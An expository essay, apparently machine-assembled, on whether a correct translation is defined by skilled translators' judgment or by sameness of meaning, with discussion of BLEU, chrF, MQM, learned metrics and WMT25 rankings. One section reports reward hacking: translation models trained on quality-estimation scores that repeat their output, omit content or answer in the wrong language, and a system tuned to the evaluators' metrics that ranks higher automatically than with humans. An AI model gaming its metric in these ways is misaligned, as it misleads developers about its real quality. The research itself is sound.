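# Defining "translate": human judgment or an independent criterion of correctness

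## Two ways to say what "translate" means

Machine translation is the use of computers to turn text in one language into text in another. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that Google Translate alone translates hundreds of billions of words a day between more than 100 languages. The text a system starts from is called the source. The text it produces and the language of that text are both called the target.

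Anyone who wants to check whether a system has translated a sentence correctly, or to train a system to do so, needs some account of what a correct translation is, even though the task looks well defined and much narrower than giving sound advice or writing a good essay. That account can be a human definition or an independent criterion. Under a human definition, a translation is correct if people with the right skills would write it or accept it. An independent criterion instead defines correctness by the translation's relation to the source, such as having the same meaning, regardless of anyone's verdict.

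The two definitions pick out the same translations for most sentences in most well-known languages, which is probably why people rarely choose between them. They differ when the human judges are wrong or when there are no judges.

### Writing it, accepting it, or getting the meaning right

The Spanish sentence "Estoy constipado" shows the difference. In Spain it means "I have a cold", but a translator who goes by the word's resemblance to English will write "I am constipated". The usual Spanish word for constipation is *estreñimiento*, the main term in the *Constipation* entry of DeCS, a multilingual vocabulary of health terms. The entry also lists *constipación de vientre* ("constipation of the belly") as an alternative, so the resemblance is not purely accidental, and speakers in parts of Latin America do use *constipado* for the bowels.

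One definition, which can be called the production definition, is that a translation is correct if skilled translators would write it. The idea has a long history in the field. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed a way to score translations automatically, based on the principle that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. *BLEU* measures closeness by degree, while the production definition gives a yes or a no, but both use what professionals write as the standard. *BLEU* also observed that a sentence typically has many "perfect" translations. The production definition therefore has to accept anything that some skilled translator would write, such as "I have a cold", "I've got a cold" and "I've caught a cold".

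The approval definition requires less effort from the translators. A translation is correct if skilled translators, shown it with the source, would accept it. "I am suffering from a cold at present" is a clumsy translation of two Spanish words, and perhaps no professional would produce it, but most would accept it if asked only whether it is correct. Translators can also produce a translation they would not accept. A tired translator can write "I am constipated" at the end of a long day and strike it out the next morning. To exclude such mistakes, a defender of the production definition has to specify that the translators work under good conditions, with time, context and a dictionary.

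Neither version includes meaning, though an independent criterion usually does. *Defining Translation Quality* (Koby, Fields and colleagues, 2014) gives what it calls a narrow definition, under which a high-quality translation conveys the complete message of the source, including its denotation, connotation, nuance and style, in correct and culturally appropriate language. The definition adds that the result should in most cases read as if a native speaker had written it, which brings in an imagined writer but not a judge. The paper's rival broad definition requires the accuracy and fluency that the audience and purpose call for, along with whatever else the customer and the translator have agreed. People set these requirements, but whether a translation then meets them need not depend on anyone's approval.

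That article's five writers disagree sharply about which definition the translation industry should use, and Koby and Lacruz later cited the two definitions as evidence that there is no consensus on what a high-quality translation is. The disagreement is mostly about whether the requirements are fixed or negotiable, which is a separate question from whether the standard should be human judgment or an independent criterion.

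"Same meaning" is hard to test directly, so people have looked for independent criteria that are easier to apply. One is that translating the translation back should produce the original, although "I am constipated" can pass this test if the back-translation repeats the mistake. Another is that a reader of the translation should be able to answer questions about the source correctly. A reader of "I have a cold" can say what is wrong with the speaker, but a reader of "I am constipated" would get it wrong.

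### Defining, measuring and training

Besides defining correctness, a developer needs to measure it and needs a training signal, which is a number that the training procedure can raise or lower. The definition, the measurement and the training signal are easy to confuse, and knowing roughly how people build and score a translation system helps show where that happens.

Developers start with parallel text, which consists of source sentences paired with translations. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, training adjusts the model to give the existing translation a higher probability given the source, P(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₙ), where the x's are the pieces of the source sentence and the y's are the pieces of its translation. If the training data pair "Estoy constipado" with "I have a cold", the model becomes more likely to produce that translation, just as it would become more likely to produce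 "I am constipated" if the data contained that instead.

To score the finished system, developers run it on new sentences. They can then have people, called raters, judge the quality of the translations, or they can compute a metric, which is a formula or model that scores translations automatically. Many metrics compare the system's output with a reference translation, a human translation of the same source used as a standard. Others use only the source and the output.

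A crude metric shows how a measure can differ from a definition. If the reference is "I have a cold" and the score is the share of an output's words that also occur in it, "I've caught a cold" scores two out of four. "I have a cough" scores three out of four, though it is plainly the worse translation. No professional would write it for this source, so the production definition excludes it, and the fault is in the measure. Papineni and colleagues use longer stretches of words as well as single ones, and they need their scores to match human judgment only on average over a whole test set, where many such accidents cancel out.

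Jurafsky and Martin call automatic metrics temporary proxies for human evaluation, and add that developers can also use them in training. Training on a metric is a larger step than measuring with it, because a bad measure only misreports how good a system is, while a bad training signal changes the system. If the metric gives "I have a cough" a higher score, training makes the system produce that sentence more often.

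The Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-stage method for turning a general language model into a translator. The model first learns to imitate existing translations. People wrote some of these, mainly for languages with less data. Another model, Gemini, wrote the rest. It produced 128 candidates for each chosen source text, and a metric picked the best. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own translations and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Several of the scores come from learned metrics, which are models trained to predict how human raters would judge a translation. One of these metrics learned from errors that raters had marked between 2020 and 2023. After training, professional translators marked the errors in a sample of the new system's output.

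Both human definitions apply here. Imitation fits the production definition, at least where people wrote the translations. The learned metrics stand in for human approval, and they also affect the first stage, since the developers use one of them to select which of Gemini's translations the model imitates. In the final check, people judge the translations directly. Meanwhile, the developers instruct the model to convey the meaning and nuances of the original, which is an independent criterion. They have no direct measure of meaning to train on, so they use scores that they hope correlate with it.

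### Votes and exit polls

A developer who relies on raters in this way doesn't necessarily think that their approval makes a translation correct. Votes and exit polls are both counts of what people say and can look the same on paper, but votes determine who wins an election, while an exit poll is only evidence of who won and can be wrong. The developer may treat the raters' approval as evidence of the same kind.

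Human judgment of a translation can be constitutive, meaning that it makes the translation correct, or evidential, meaning that it only indicates that the translation is correct. Someone who holds that "I have a cold" is correct because it means what "Estoy constipado" means can still hire hundreds of raters. The raters know Spanish, asking them is the most practical way to find out whether the translation is correct, and their agreement is good evidence. Under the narrow definition of Koby and colleagues, for example, the message either came across completely or it did not, and the rater reports which.

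The sentence "all the raters accepted it, and it is wrong" separates the two uses. If the raters' judgment is evidence of correctness (the evidential view), the sentence describes an ordinary discovery. If acceptance by exactly these raters is what makes a translation correct (the constitutive view), the sentence contradicts itself. The views also differ when two raters disagree over a translation of "I have a cold". On the evidential view, at least one of them has made a mistake, and it makes sense to ask which, to bring in a third person, or to give more weight to the rater from Madrid. On the constitutive view, there may be nothing further to find out, only a rule for counting verdicts to apply.

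Conversely, someone who defines correctness as approval by skilled translators does not have to consult them each time. A dictionary or a learned metric can serve as evidence of what they would say. So a developer's tools do not show which definition the developer holds, and two teams could run identical evaluations but disagree about what the results are evidence of.

### How much rests on "skilled"

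Both human definitions refer to skilled translators, and the example shows how much they depend on the word "skilled". Suppose one group is made up of professionals who work from the Spanish of Spain, and another of English speakers who had a year or two of Spanish at school and have never seen the word *constipado*. The table gives the likely verdicts if each group takes the place of the "skilled translators".

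| Standard | Professionals | People weak in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Production: would they write it? | "I have a cold" is correct, "I am constipated" is wrong | "I am constipated" is correct, "I have a cold" is wrong |
| Approval: would they accept it? | "I have a cold" is correct, "I am constipated" is wrong | "I am constipated" is correct, "I have a cold" is probably wrong |
| Independent: does it mean the same? | "I have a cold" is correct, "I am constipated" is wrong | No change |

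The weaker group's judgment comes from not knowing the word *constipado*, not from carelessness. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish adequacy, how well a translation captures the meaning of the source, from fluency, how well it reads in the target language. They note that raters without translation expertise find it hard to keep the two apart. Fluency doesn't help here because both renderings are good English. They differ only in adequacy, which a rater can't judge without knowing the word. To someone who doesn't know it, "I have a cold" seems oddly free because nothing in it resembles *constipado*.

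Hiding the Spanish from the raters doesn't help either. The textbook describes a common arrangement in which raters who know only the target language compare the system's output with a reference translation. Their judgments are then only as good as the reference. If it wrongly says "I am constipated", they will reject the correct translation, "I have a cold", as confidently as they would reject a real error. This is one reason to include the source in the approval definition, because without it, approval only measures agreement with someone else's translation.

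A defender of the human definitions can fairly object that they specify "skilled" translators, which excludes beginners. That is right, but "skilled" is then the only word that keeps the right-hand column out, so it needs a definition. If skilled translators are those who reliably translate correctly, the definition of correct translation becomes circular. Defining skill by a diploma, years of paid work, or agreement with other translators avoids the circle, but none of these is the same as the ability to translate correctly. A certified translator from a country where *constipado* does mean "constipated" could meet all of these criteria and still get this sentence wrong.

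The most natural answer is that the professionals know what the words mean, which also explains why they do better. But then their approval seems to be a response to the meaning, which they could in principle misjudge. That makes their approval sound much more like evidence that a translation is correct than like a vote that settles whether it is. One could reply that words mean what they do only because speakers use and judge them as they do, so the definition still depends on people, though less directly. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether meaning is independent of judges at all.

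A model that has processed a lot of Spanish text may well be able to produce "I have a cold". But if it is trained on the weaker group's verdicts, each round of training will make that answer rarer while raising the model's scores. If the same group also does the final evaluation, the developer will see nothing wrong in the results.

As long as professionals are available, a developer can prevent this by asking them, and need not decide whether their judgment makes a translation correct or only indicates that it is. That gets harder when the professionals are not skilled enough or there are too few of them. When a system translates better than the people who rate it, what could show that it does, and what should it learn from? When a language has only a few qualified raters, or none that a developer can reach, what can replace their judgment? And when nobody knows both languages, does a correct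 translation still exist, and how would anyone recognize it?

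## Correct as what skilled translators would write

The production definition doesn't specify how many skilled translators would have to write a translation for it to be correct. It could mean that the only correct translation is the most common human one, that any translation typical of what skilled translators write is correct, or that a translation is correct if any one of them would write it.

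Suppose ten skilled translators translate "Estoy constipado" as someone in Madrid would mean it. Six write "I have caught a cold". Three write "I am down with a cold", which is equally good. One is tired and mistakenly writes "I am constipated".

| What counts as correct | "I have caught a cold" (six) | "I am down with a cold" (three) | "I am constipated" (one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common translation | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
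| A typical translation | Correct | Depends on how close to the others it has to be | Probably wrong |
| Any translation that one of them writes | Correct | Correct | Correct |

If only the most common translation counts as correct, three good translators are wrong. If two of the other six had happened to choose the less common wording, it would have counted as correct instead, though neither translation would be any better or worse. Longer sentences may not have a most common translation at all. For *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) collected ten human translations of each of 500 test sentences and compared them using BLEU, Papineni and colleagues' measure of overlap, which gives identical texts a score of 100. Two human translations of the same sentence scored 44.5 on average in French and 32.1 in German. Translations of short sentences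 vary too. "(The President cut off the speaker)" occurs almost 800 times in their French training data, with 36 different translations.

The typical reading does not require translators to agree exactly. *PaliBench* (2026), a benchmark for translation from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, applies something close to it. Software represents each translation as a point, with translations of similar meaning close together. The score is a machine translation's distance from the centre of three human translations, divided by the human translations' average distance from that centre. A score below 1.0 counts as within the typical range of human disagreement. The average distance for the three human translators is 0.043, but for one of them, Sujato, it is 0.048. His own translations would therefore score about 1.1 on average, which shows that they are distinctive but not that they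 are wrong.

The most natural reading is that anything a skilled translator writes is correct, since this accepts Sujato's translation and both ways of saying that someone has a cold. But it also accepts the mistranslation "I am constipated", unless the definition specifies good working conditions.

### Learning from what translators wrote

The definition is about what translators would write, while the data contain only what some translator did write, usually once per sentence. Training by imitation uses these examples directly. Ott and colleagues trained their models to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the human translation becomes more probable:

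L = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₁, …, t₁, x)

Here x is the source and the t's are the successive pieces of the human translation.

If the training data consist of the ten translations above, each abbreviated to one word, the total loss is −6 log p(caught) − 3 log p(down) − log p(constipated). It is lowest when the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best possible imitator therefore reproduces the translators' proportions, including the probability of 0.1 for the mistaken translation.

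The system's output then depends on how the developer picks a translation from these probabilities. Sampling at random gives "I am constipated" one time in ten. Taking the most probable translation gives "I have caught a cold" every time, which amounts to the most-common reading. Ott and colleagues tested this by replacing chosen words in the training text with one of two stand-ins at a fixed rate and training a new model. Sampling closely reproduced the rate. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable translation by keeping only the best few candidates at each step, produced the more common stand-in too often.

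Choosing the most probable output therefore removes rare, scattered mistakes, but not all mistakes. In two standard training sets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the translations were largely copies of the source. Beam search with five candidates produced such copies in 2.9% of its French outputs. Sampling also had problems, because the models spread their probability over far more sentences than people write. These models date from 2018, but imitation is still a stage in training newer systems such as TranslateGemma. The loss used in that stage does not distinguish a translator's good choice from a mistake.

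### Scoring by overlap

A translation system can be scored against the same kind of text it was trained on. *Facilitating Access to Multilingual COVID-19 Information via Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes the typical procedure, in which developers hold out a small part of the training data, use its human translations as references, and measure how much of the system's output overlaps with them.

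One widely used overlap score is chrF, an F-score over sequences of characters. As *Anticipation-Free Training for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2022) defines it, precision (chrP) is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall (chrR) is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. The formula combines them:

chrFβ = (1 + β²) · chrP · chrR / (β² · chrP + chrR)

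The number β sets how much more recall counts than precision, and is usually 2. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) sets out the standard version, which ignores spaces and averages precision and recall over sequences of one to six characters. The same formula works for whole words. With β = 1 it becomes the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

Suppose the reference is "I have caught a cold". The output "I have caught a bus" shares four of the reference's five words, while "I am down with a cold" shares three.

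| Output | Word precision | Word recall | Word F1 | chrF (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have caught a bus" | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| "I am down with a cold" | 3/6 | 3/5 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The wrong translation scores higher on both measures, and the gap is wider when overlap is measured in characters. Overlap gives "have" as much weight as "cold", though only "cold" tells the reader what is the matter.

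Ott and colleagues give a real example of a valid translation with a low BLEU score. The source sentence is "Should this election be decided two months after we ..." The French reference uses the feminine noun *élection*, but one of the model's translations used the masculine *choix* ("choice"), which changed the forms of other words in the sentence. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that BLEU with ordinary references systematically favours literal translations that keep the source word order, and that optimizing a system for the score moves it towards the style of the references.

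Adding references fixes only some cases. If "I am down with a cold" is a second reference, the same output scores 1.0, higher than the bus sentence. But "I've got a cold", which none of the ten translators wrote, has a word F1 of at most 0.44 against either reference, while the bus sentence still has 0.80. Averaging over all ten translators doesn't help either, since the bus sentence gets 0.61 and "I've got a cold" gets 0.39. A sentence can therefore be close to what translators typically write and still be wrong.

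Even so, extra references help on average. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, compared automatic metric scores with human judgments of English–Czech translations, using a rank correlation where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Averaged over six metrics, the correlation was 0.154 with the best single reference. With four references, it was 0.166 using the average score and 0.165 using the score against the closest reference. Using the closest reference fits the reading on which any skilled translation will do, while averaging is nearer to the typical reading. The two methods gave almost the same result. Most of the gain came from the first seven references.

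Overlap scores were easier to defend when systems were poor, because a bad translation usually looks unlike any good one. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing output with a merely good-enough translation becomes misleading as machine and human translations converge in quality. By then, a difference between the output and the reference often means that both wordings are acceptable, or that the output is good and the reference is flawed.

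### When the reference is wrong

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined how often references are flawed. They used results from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Raters there also scored the human references under MQM, a protocol that marks errors and weights them by severity. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs with data. The exception was Chinese to English in 2023, where it ranked 12th of 16.

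In 2024 no reference ranked first in any of the three language pairs. The Japanese–Chinese reference came second of 15, the English–Spanish one eighth of 15, and the two English–German references sixth and ninth of 19. The best system led the highest-ranked reference in each pair by only 0.13 to 0.43 points per segment (usually a sentence or a short passage), on a scale where an ordinary minor error counts as one point and a major error as five.

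Raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. The range partly reflects differences in how strictly they marked, since the pairs with the most reference segments with marked errors also had the most errors marked in machine output. A reference with many marked segments can still be better than the alternatives. In the 2022 English–Chinese campaign, the reference ranked first even though raters marked errors in 86% of its segments.

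To find out what flawed references do to scores, Kim and colleagues deliberately damaged good ones. They took 705 English segments with German, Chinese and Korean references and applied seven kinds of damage:

- scrambling or deleting characters
- leaving fragments in English
- replacing the reference with a translation into a third language
- replacing it with a neighbouring segment
- appending a neighbouring segment
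- reversing the polarity, so that "improved" becomes "did not improve"
- swapping names for other names

They then rescored the same machine translations with five metrics that use a reference. Three others use only the source, so damage to the reference cannot affect them. A metric failed on a segment if it scored the translation higher against the damaged reference than against the clean one. This is a lenient test, because a lower score counts as a pass even though the translation has not changed. For example, appending a neighbouring segment to the reference lowered the translations' chrF scores by 13 points on average, which counts as a pass.

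On six kinds of damage, no metric failed in more than 14% of segments. Failure rates were higher for swapped names, which were tested on the segments where software had found a name. The rate was 98% for chrF and 95% for BERTScore, which compares words by their representations in a language model. It was 65% for UniTE, a learned metric, and 27% and 23% for two stronger learned metrics, XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL. These two failed more often, at 38% and 30%, when the segment had few names to swap. Real references are closer to this case, since 87% of those with a marked name error had exactly one. In rankings of nine systems, swapped names also changed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs with chrF, and of one to three pairs with the two strongest metrics.

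Kim and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that no metric detects a swapped name. The two strongest metrics scored the clean reference at least as high as the damaged one in about three quarters of segments. The chrF figure is also suspicious. Putting a wrong name into a reference should normally reduce its overlap with a translation that has the right name, yet scores rose by 43 points on average. In the paper's German example, the English source sentence is about battery life and contains no name. The damaged reference adds the surname Weber at the front, but it also rewords the rest of the sentence. If many test items are like this, the rewording could explain much of the rise, and the results for the other metrics are in doubt too.

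A smaller check used the translators' own errors. One of the two English–German references from 2024 had no marked errors in 288 segments, and Kim and colleagues scored it against the other as if it were a system's output. Its average chrF score was 59.9 where the other reference had no marked errors and 52.2 where it had some. The XCOMET-XXL score also fell, but so did the score from COMETKIWI-XXL, which doesn't use references. The segments with flawed references are probably harder to translate, so the fall in scores can't all be due to the errors.

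### Better translators and more time

All these counts depend on raters being able to say that a professional's translation is wrong. If a translation were correct simply because a skilled translator wrote it, there would be no errors to find. A rater who marks an error in a reference is using some other standard, such as whether the translation has the same meaning as the source or whether a competent reader would accept it. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) proposes selecting the most adequate human translation of each sentence, which also requires a standard other than professional authorship.

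A defender of the production definition can reply that it refers to what skilled translators would write, not to whatever an agency delivers on deadline, and that better translators, or the same ones with more time, would have avoided the error. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová et al., 2023) provides some evidence for this. It compares three agency translations of English news into Czech with a version by two experts in both the theory and the practice of translation. One expert drafted, the other criticized the draft against the source, and they discussed each point until both were satisfied, without trying to save time.

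Eleven raters, among them four professional translators, scored 160 segments on a scale from 0 to 6. The experts' version had the highest average in every category, from spelling to meaning. Each agency translation was rated above it on overall quality in only 4% to 6% of cases. One agency translator rendered Professor Blair Grubb as a professor at "Blair Brubb university", an error the translator would probably have caught by rechecking the source.

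The experiment does not separate the effect of better translators from that of more time. One of the two experts also co-wrote the paper, and raters could sometimes recognize where a translation came from. Still, the experiment makes the reply plausible for many ordinary errors. Better conditions would probably remove "I am constipated" from the ten translators' answers and keep both good translations.

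It is harder to say when the conditions are good enough. If they are good enough only when no errors remain, the definition is circular, just as it is when "skilled" means "reliably correct". A defender can avoid this by fixing the conditions in advance, for example by requiring two experts, a full revision and agreement on every sentence. But two experts can agree on a mistake, and Zouhar and colleagues concede that they have no formal proof that their translations are optimal. When they examined the segments where raters had preferred an agency version, they decided that the raters were wrong in most cases. One rater had changed the correct Czech form of Narendra Modi's name to an incorrect one. Zouhar and colleagues relied on Czech spelling to show this was an error, not on the fact that experts had written the original translation.

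Better translations don't always make better references either. When Zouhar and Bojar scored machine output against the experts' translations, the scores agreed with human judgments slightly less well than scores based on a good agency's translations (0.147 against 0.154). Their explanation is that the experts often restructured sentences to read naturally in Czech, while the systems stayed closer to the English.

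## Correct as what skilled translators would approve

The approval definition accepts good translations that no skilled translator would have written, because most people recognize more good translations than they would produce. Raters can therefore prefer a translation to any they could have written, and their preferences give developers a signal not available from imitating human translations.

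Raters did this in the 2025 round of WMT (WMT25). Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human references from professional agencies reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16. They note that the raters' taste in style may explain part of this result.

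A researcher with translation experience then reread 40 of the English–Serbian documents in nine versions. She marked errors, as well as passages that departed from the source's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Such passages made up 5.7% of the words from GemTrans, a system in the middle of the official ranking, and about 4.2% of the words in the human translation. GemTrans also had errors in 9.6% of its words, so its translations were not better overall. These figures reflect one reader's judgment, but they show that she could recognize good phrasing that the professional hadn't come up with.

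### From a verdict to a number

Evaluation campaigns need more than a yes or a no, so they use protocols that turn raters' verdicts into scores. Under MQM, a professional translator reads the source and the translation and marks each stretch of text that contains an error. For each error, the rater chooses a severity, minor or major, and a type from a two-level list, such as "fluency/grammar" or "accuracy/mistranslation". The rater does not score the translation as a whole. A formula does that, generally with the weights that Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) give in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*:

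penalty = 5 × (number of major errors) + 1 × (number of minor errors)

Zero is the best possible result. WMT prints the penalty with a minus sign, so that higher is better.

Suppose someone in Madrid writes "Estoy constipado, así que hoy no voy a la oficina" ("I have a cold, so I'm not going to the office today"), and two systems translate it. Both make two minor errors, writing "don't go" for "am not going" and omitting "the" before "office". One also makes a major error, translating "constipado" as "constipated". The other makes a third minor error, omitting "a" before "cold".

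| Translation | Rater who catches every error | Rater who misses "constipated" |
|---|---|---|
| "I am constipated, so today I don't go to office" | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| "I have cold, so today I don't go to office" | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Missing one error changes a score from 7 to 2 and reverses the ranking of the two translations. The second rater marked every grammatical error correctly but still prefers the translation that gets the illness wrong.

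ESA drops the error types and the formula. The rater marks minor and major errors, then scores the segment from 0 to 100 on a slider, where 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". Marking the errors first is supposed to make the score more reliable, because the rater can see them when choosing a score. ESA also lets the rater decide how much an error matters, whereas under MQM five minor errors always weigh as much as one reversed meaning. Under either protocol, a rater who doesn't notice "constipated" will score the segment too high.

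Such oversights occurred in the official English–Serbian ratings. The researcher who reread the documents found obviously incorrect or non-existent words that nobody had marked, and correct passages that raters had marked as errors. Some raters had marked every word of a segment because it was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, then scored the segment anywhere from 10 to 90 points.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, measured how far professional raters differ. Under ordinary ESA, two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 15.9 points on average, and one rater's scores for the same translation on two occasions differed by 5.9. Zouhar and colleagues argue that raters miss errors when they see a translation by itself, and propose showing several translations at once. In a second experiment with different raters, showing three translations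 instead of one reduced the gap between raters from 20.0 points to 17.0, and the time per segment from 78 seconds to 54. But the raters also marked fewer errors per segment, 1.5 instead of 1.9, so their closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they overlook less.

Both protocols also capture less than approval could express. Raters can only mark faults, so an inspired translation and a dull but accurate one can both receive no error marks. ESA's slider doesn't help much if raters base the score on the errors they have marked. Literary texts received the highest scores of any domain at WMT25, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that marking errors may reward translations that are technically clean but miss the author's voice.

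### From ratings to a training signal

The WMT25 raters who used ESA took between 23 and 101 seconds per segment on average, depending on the language pair. Training a system takes far more scores than people can give at that speed, so developers train a learned metric to predict them. As *PEAR* (2026) describes the usual method, training adjusts the metric g to fit the human scores, commonly by making the squared error as small as possible:

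Σ (g(s, t, r) − h)²

Here s is the source, t the translation, r a reference and h the rater's score. Quality estimation leaves out r, so the metric scores the translation from the source alone. Lavie and colleagues describe two widely used metrics trained on the same ratings, COMET-22 with references and COMETKIWI without. Many of those ratings come from WMT campaigns between 2017 and 2019, when systems made rather different mistakes from today's.

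The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the scores. If a share p of raters miss "constipated" in the example above, the average penalty for that translation is

2p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 5p

The other translation stays at 3. If 70% of raters miss the error, the average is 3.5, and a perfectly fitted metric ranks the two translations correctly even though most raters ranked them incorrectly. If 90% miss it, the average is 2.5, and the metric ranks them incorrectly too. Averaging can therefore correct the majority's ranking, but only if enough raters notice the error.

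A real metric rarely has many ratings of the same translation, so it has to estimate the score from ratings of other sentences, and that estimate can be wrong even when no rater made a mistake. Lavie and colleagues report that current metrics are still susceptible to fluent text unrelated to the source. They also found that metrics based on large language models were the best at identifying the better of two systems overall, but did less well on single segments. On segments, older reference-based measures, including chrF, outranked strong recent learned metrics, a result that Lavie and colleagues call surprising and have not fully explained. Segment-level performance matters more for training than system rankings do, because a developer who trains on a metric relies on its scores for single translations.

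One way to use those scores is selection, as when the TranslateGemma team kept the highest-scoring of Gemini's 128 candidates. A related method, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, uses the other candidates as stand-in references and picks the candidate with the highest average score against them:

best translation = the t in C that maximizes (1/|C|) Σ u(t, t′), summed over all t′ in C

C is the set of candidates and u is the metric. This resembles the typical reading of the production definition, except that the system's own translations replace those of skilled translators.

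Choosing the candidate translation with the highest score makes errors in the metric more harmful, because a candidate may score highest only by the metric's mistake. Suppose 99 out of 100 candidates are acceptable and the metric wrongly gives the bad one the highest score. A system that picked at random would return the bad translation one time in a hundred, but one that picks the highest score returns it every time.

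Reinforcement learning goes further, because the score changes the system itself. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports that some models trained only on a quality-estimation score repeated their own translation, which raised the score because the metric processed the repetition as if it were a reference. Others paraphrased the source instead of translating it, added redundant text, left out essential content or answered in the wrong language. *RIVAL* (2025) uses the common name for this, reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the training signal instead of doing the intended task.

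No competent rater would approve of such output. But raters had probably seen little of it when they produced the ratings, so the metric had few examples from which to learn that they would reject it. The remedy in *Mending the Holes* includes adding word alignment to the training signal, which was critical in preventing omissions and additions. Word alignment matches the words of the source with their counterparts in the translation. It is a crude test of whether the source's content is there, not a prediction of whether anyone would approve.

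Training on a learned metric can also produce translations that people like better. *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues, 2025) used a quality-estimation model as a stand-in for human preferences and confirmed the improvement with human evaluation. So a metric can be good enough to improve a system and still overstate how much it has improved.

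### Two rankings of the same systems

WMT25 tested this on a large scale by ranking the same systems both automatically and by human ratings. For most language pairs, the automatic ranking combined five scorers: two learned metrics that use a reference, one quality-estimation metric, and two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, prompted to produce ESA ratings. The organizers put the scores on a common scale, averaged them, and converted the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got a score equal to the number of systems.

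Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published this ranking first, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, and warned that they expected it to favour systems that choose among their own candidates by quality estimation or MBR decoding. Such a system has already searched for output that a metric scores highly, so an evaluation that uses the same metric or a similar one partly measures how well the system searched. Combining several scorers only partly solves the problem, because learned metrics tend to agree with one another even when they are wrong. The organizers had added the language models partly to reduce this bias, but some participants had used the same prompting method as a training reward.

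The human ratings confirmed the warning. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. In the human ranking, it statistically tied with the top entry in only two of the 16 pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro in five pairs.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT: automatic rank | Shy-hunyuan-MT: human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro: automatic rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro: human score |
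|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| English–Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

The Arabic result is a special case, because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. For the other results, Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from Shy-hunyuan-MT's training. Its developers used reinforcement learning with two rewards. One was a larger version of XCOMET, a learned metric used in the automatic ranking, and the other was a language model prompted much like the two judges.

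The separate scores for English–Czech fit that explanation fairly well.

| Scorer | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL (learned metric) | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (learned metric) | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| CometKiwi-XL (quality estimation) | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4.1 as rater | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Command A as rater | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| Human rating | 87.1 | 88.7 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both language models scored Gemini higher, as human raters did. This is only suggestive, since WMT25 did not include a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without these rewards. The training doesn't seem to have produced a bad translator. Among openly available systems with at most 20 billion parameters, raters placed Shy-hunyuan-MT in the top group in ten language pairs.

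The organizers also used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human rating, with some preference for small open ones. The others kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system that raters would have liked might therefore have been excluded from human rating because the metrics scored it poorly.

### Who counts as skilled?

A metric's failures do not refute the approval definition, because a metric's score is not anyone's approval. Errors that raters miss are a more direct problem. If actual raters' approval made a translation correct, "I am constipated" would be correct whenever the raters overlooked the mistake. A defender will therefore say that the definition refers to skilled raters with enough time and context.

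A definition could fairly easily specify time and context, for example by requiring raters to see the whole document and spend an hour per page. Actual evaluation campaigns often fall short of this. The English–Ukrainian raters at WMT25 spent an average of 0.3 seconds per source word, which is about the time it takes to read the source alone, though they may have already read it when rating another system's translation. Raters who used MQM saw at most 12 source sentences of a document.

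"Skilled" is harder to explain. As with the production definition, explaining it as "able to recognize correct translations" would be circular. Nobody could learn what a prime number is from the true statement that a number is prime if people who can recognize primes would recognize it as prime. Philosophers who define colours by how things look to normal observers must similarly explain "normal".

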